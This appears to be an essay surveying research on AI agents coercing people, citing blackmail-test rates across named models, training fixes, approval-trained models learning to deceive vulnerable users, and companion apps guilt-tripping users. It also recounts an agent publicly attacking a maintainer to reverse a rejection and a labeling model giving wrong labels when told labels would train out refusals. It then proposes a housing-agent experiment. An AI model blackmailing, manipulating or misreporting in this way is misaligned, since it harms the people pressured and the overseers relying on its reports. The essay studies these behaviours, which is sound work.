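*From 8B to Frontier* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the test to 22 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 blackmailed Kyle in 0% or 1% of runs, even when the instructions said that no human would review their actions or that all strategies were acceptable. Other recent models did no better than those of 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed him in 95% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99%.

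The low rates are good news, but a model that never misbehaves in 100 runs could still have a true misbehavior rate of nearly 4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also explicitly identified the scenario as a test, which makes its perfect score harder to interpret.

Wording can make a large difference to models in between. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, an earlier post by the same team, describes tests of seven smaller models. Ministral 8B blackmailed Kyle in 18% of runs. A few extra lines telling it to use personal information and not hold back raised the rate to 68%. Even without those lines, it mentioned the affair as possible leverage in 99 of 100 runs, but usually sent a polite email instead. A company that writes "use everything at your disposal" into an agent's instructions may be removing the only restraint that keeps the agent from blackmailing someone.

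Anthropic has explained how it reduced the problem in its own models. In 2025 its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, with hardly any examples of agents using tools. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the test. Across three such scenarios, including the blackmail one, misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasoning about why the AI declined, it fell to about 3%.

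A quite different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked equally well with far less data. Models trained on these examples also did better in separate audits for other kinds of misconduct, whereas training on close copies of the test had improved the test score without making the model much safer elsewhere.

This is the best evidence so far that training for judgment can stop coercion that a written rule doesn't mention. It also suggests a risk in using injury thresholds, because a model trained on examples of avoiding listed injuries may avoid those injuries and little else.

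In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models and found mostly sabotage, fraud and false labeling. In one simulation, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. They also recount a real case in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected a code change submitted by an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

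The attack left no injury that a doctor could find. One incident can't show how common such behavior is, but it does show that an agent can pressure someone outside an invented company.

### Training on approval

In the blackmail tests, the motive came from the prompt, but it can also come from training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users whose approval they could win that way. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else, so an average over all conversations would have looked reassuring.

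In further experiments, another model removed problematic answers during training. This helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The theory predicts a similar result when an optimizer faces a filter with gaps, although this filter screened for manipulation rather than injury.

The users in that study were simulated, and the models are now old. Two later findings are consistent with its results. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting their training examples with the preference model that Anthropic used to predict which answers people prefer. This reduced misbehavior even less than keeping only the examples in which the AI had declined to misbehave. They think the preference model was a poor guide to how an agent should behave in such situations.

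In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, using an automated method that protects users' privacy. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's view of reality, lead them to value judgments that weren't their own, or get them to act against their values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of disempowerment.

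A model trained on those ratings would therefore have some incentive to disempower people. The study is limited to one company's product and measures potential rather than confirmed damage. Much of what it describes is flattery, or doing people's thinking for them at their request, rather than pressure. Still, at a rate of one in a thousand, a service with a million conversations a day would have 1,000 severe cases daily, and few of those users would ever have an injury to report.

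Records from companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, show pressure on users more directly. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells across six popular apps. In roughly two in five, the app replied manipulatively, for example by making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In separate experiments with about 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity explained the effect better than enjoyment did.

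Users could close the app, so most of these tactics are manipulation rather than coercion. The audit can't establish whether a company designed the replies or a model learned them in training. Either way, they serve the company's interest in keeping people online, and a test for injury would allow nearly all of them.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given a model an explicit injury threshold and a goal that coercion would serve, then recorded what it did. The closest result is for DeepSeek V4 Pro in *From 8B to Frontier*, which describes its safety condition as an instruction not to jeopardize human safety. With that instruction, the model left Kyle to die in 10% to 13% of runs, down from 91%, but still blackmailed him in 64%, down from 99%.

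The instruction probably included all three of Anthropic's original lines, one of which forbids using personal affairs as leverage. If so, DeepSeek V4 Pro was breaking a rule against coercion rather than exploiting a rule about injury, even though the result looks like what an injury threshold would produce. Leaks of confidential documents also fell, from 54% to 12%, which is hard to explain if the model had been given only the line about human safety. Other models also responded differently to the same condition, which cut blackmail by DeepSeek V4 Flash from 95% to 10%.

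The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a public version of the blackmail test, *Agentic Misalignment*, that already lets researchers choose whether to add the safety instructions. Adding a version of those instructions that mentions only injury would be an easy first step toward a proper test. But the scenario leaves the model no honest way to succeed, so a better test would use something like the housing agent, which can also get tenants to move by making them a good offer.

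Researchers would tell the agent to get as many tenants as possible to agree, and would give it some money to offer and some power over repairs, deposits and references. They would then randomly assign each conversation to one of five conditions.

| Condition | Rule added to the goal |
|---|---|
| No limit | None |
| Placebo | A rule of similar length about something irrelevant, such as formatting |
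| Injury threshold | Do nothing likely to cause physical injury or a diagnosable mental illness |
| Coercion rule | Do not threaten tenants with less than they are entitled to, or take away their alternatives to gain leverage |
| Both | The injury threshold and the coercion rule |

If the injury threshold permits coercion, threats about deposits and references should be about as common under it as under the placebo. They might be more common if an agent that would otherwise have threatened violence makes these milder threats instead. If the injury threshold reduced such threats nearly as much as the coercion rule did, that would be evidence against the claim. This could well happen with a model trained for judgment, which may generalize from any rule about harm to treating people decently.

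The researchers can't test the central claim with instructions alone, because it concerns optimization. They would also need to train copies of a small model to maximize the number of agreements, with a penalty for measured injury above the limit, and count threats at regular intervals. If the theory is right, injuries would stay within the limit while threats became more common during training. If threats stayed rare even though tenants gave in to them, the theory would have failed an important test.

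Half of the tenants should respond to threats by calling a lawyer, and the agent should be able to find out which half. If it threatened only the tenants who give in, the threats would be part of how it gets agreements rather than stray output. Carroll and colleagues discuss looking for intent in a similar way, by changing how a system's actions affect the world and seeing whether its behavior adapts.

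The tenants would have to be simulated, at least at first, because nobody should threaten real people with losing their homes for an experiment. The results might not carry over to real people. In the DeepMind study, the model used manipulative cues in 22.3% of replies to simulated people under non-explicit steering, compared with 8.8% for real people. A later version could use volunteers with only a small bonus at stake, and tell them the truth afterwards.

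Counting the threats would be the hardest part. Human raters who don't know which rule the agent was following should check a large sample, including veiled threats and threats the agent makes through someone else. Models could label the rest, if used carefully. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Mythos Preview to label conversations in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. When told that an accurate label would help train models out of such refusals, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. With a stricter definition, the rate fell to 7%, mainly because the model usually declined to give a label. A model that labels threats in a coercion experiment should therefore have a precise definition of a threat, an option to abstain, and no information about how its labels will be used.

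The experiment would also need more runs than most of those above. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in threats from 10% to 15% of conversations, it would need about 690 conversations in each condition. Lynch and colleagues used only 20 per model for their simulated workplaces. An agent that threatened nobody in 20 conversations could still have a true threat rate of about 16%.
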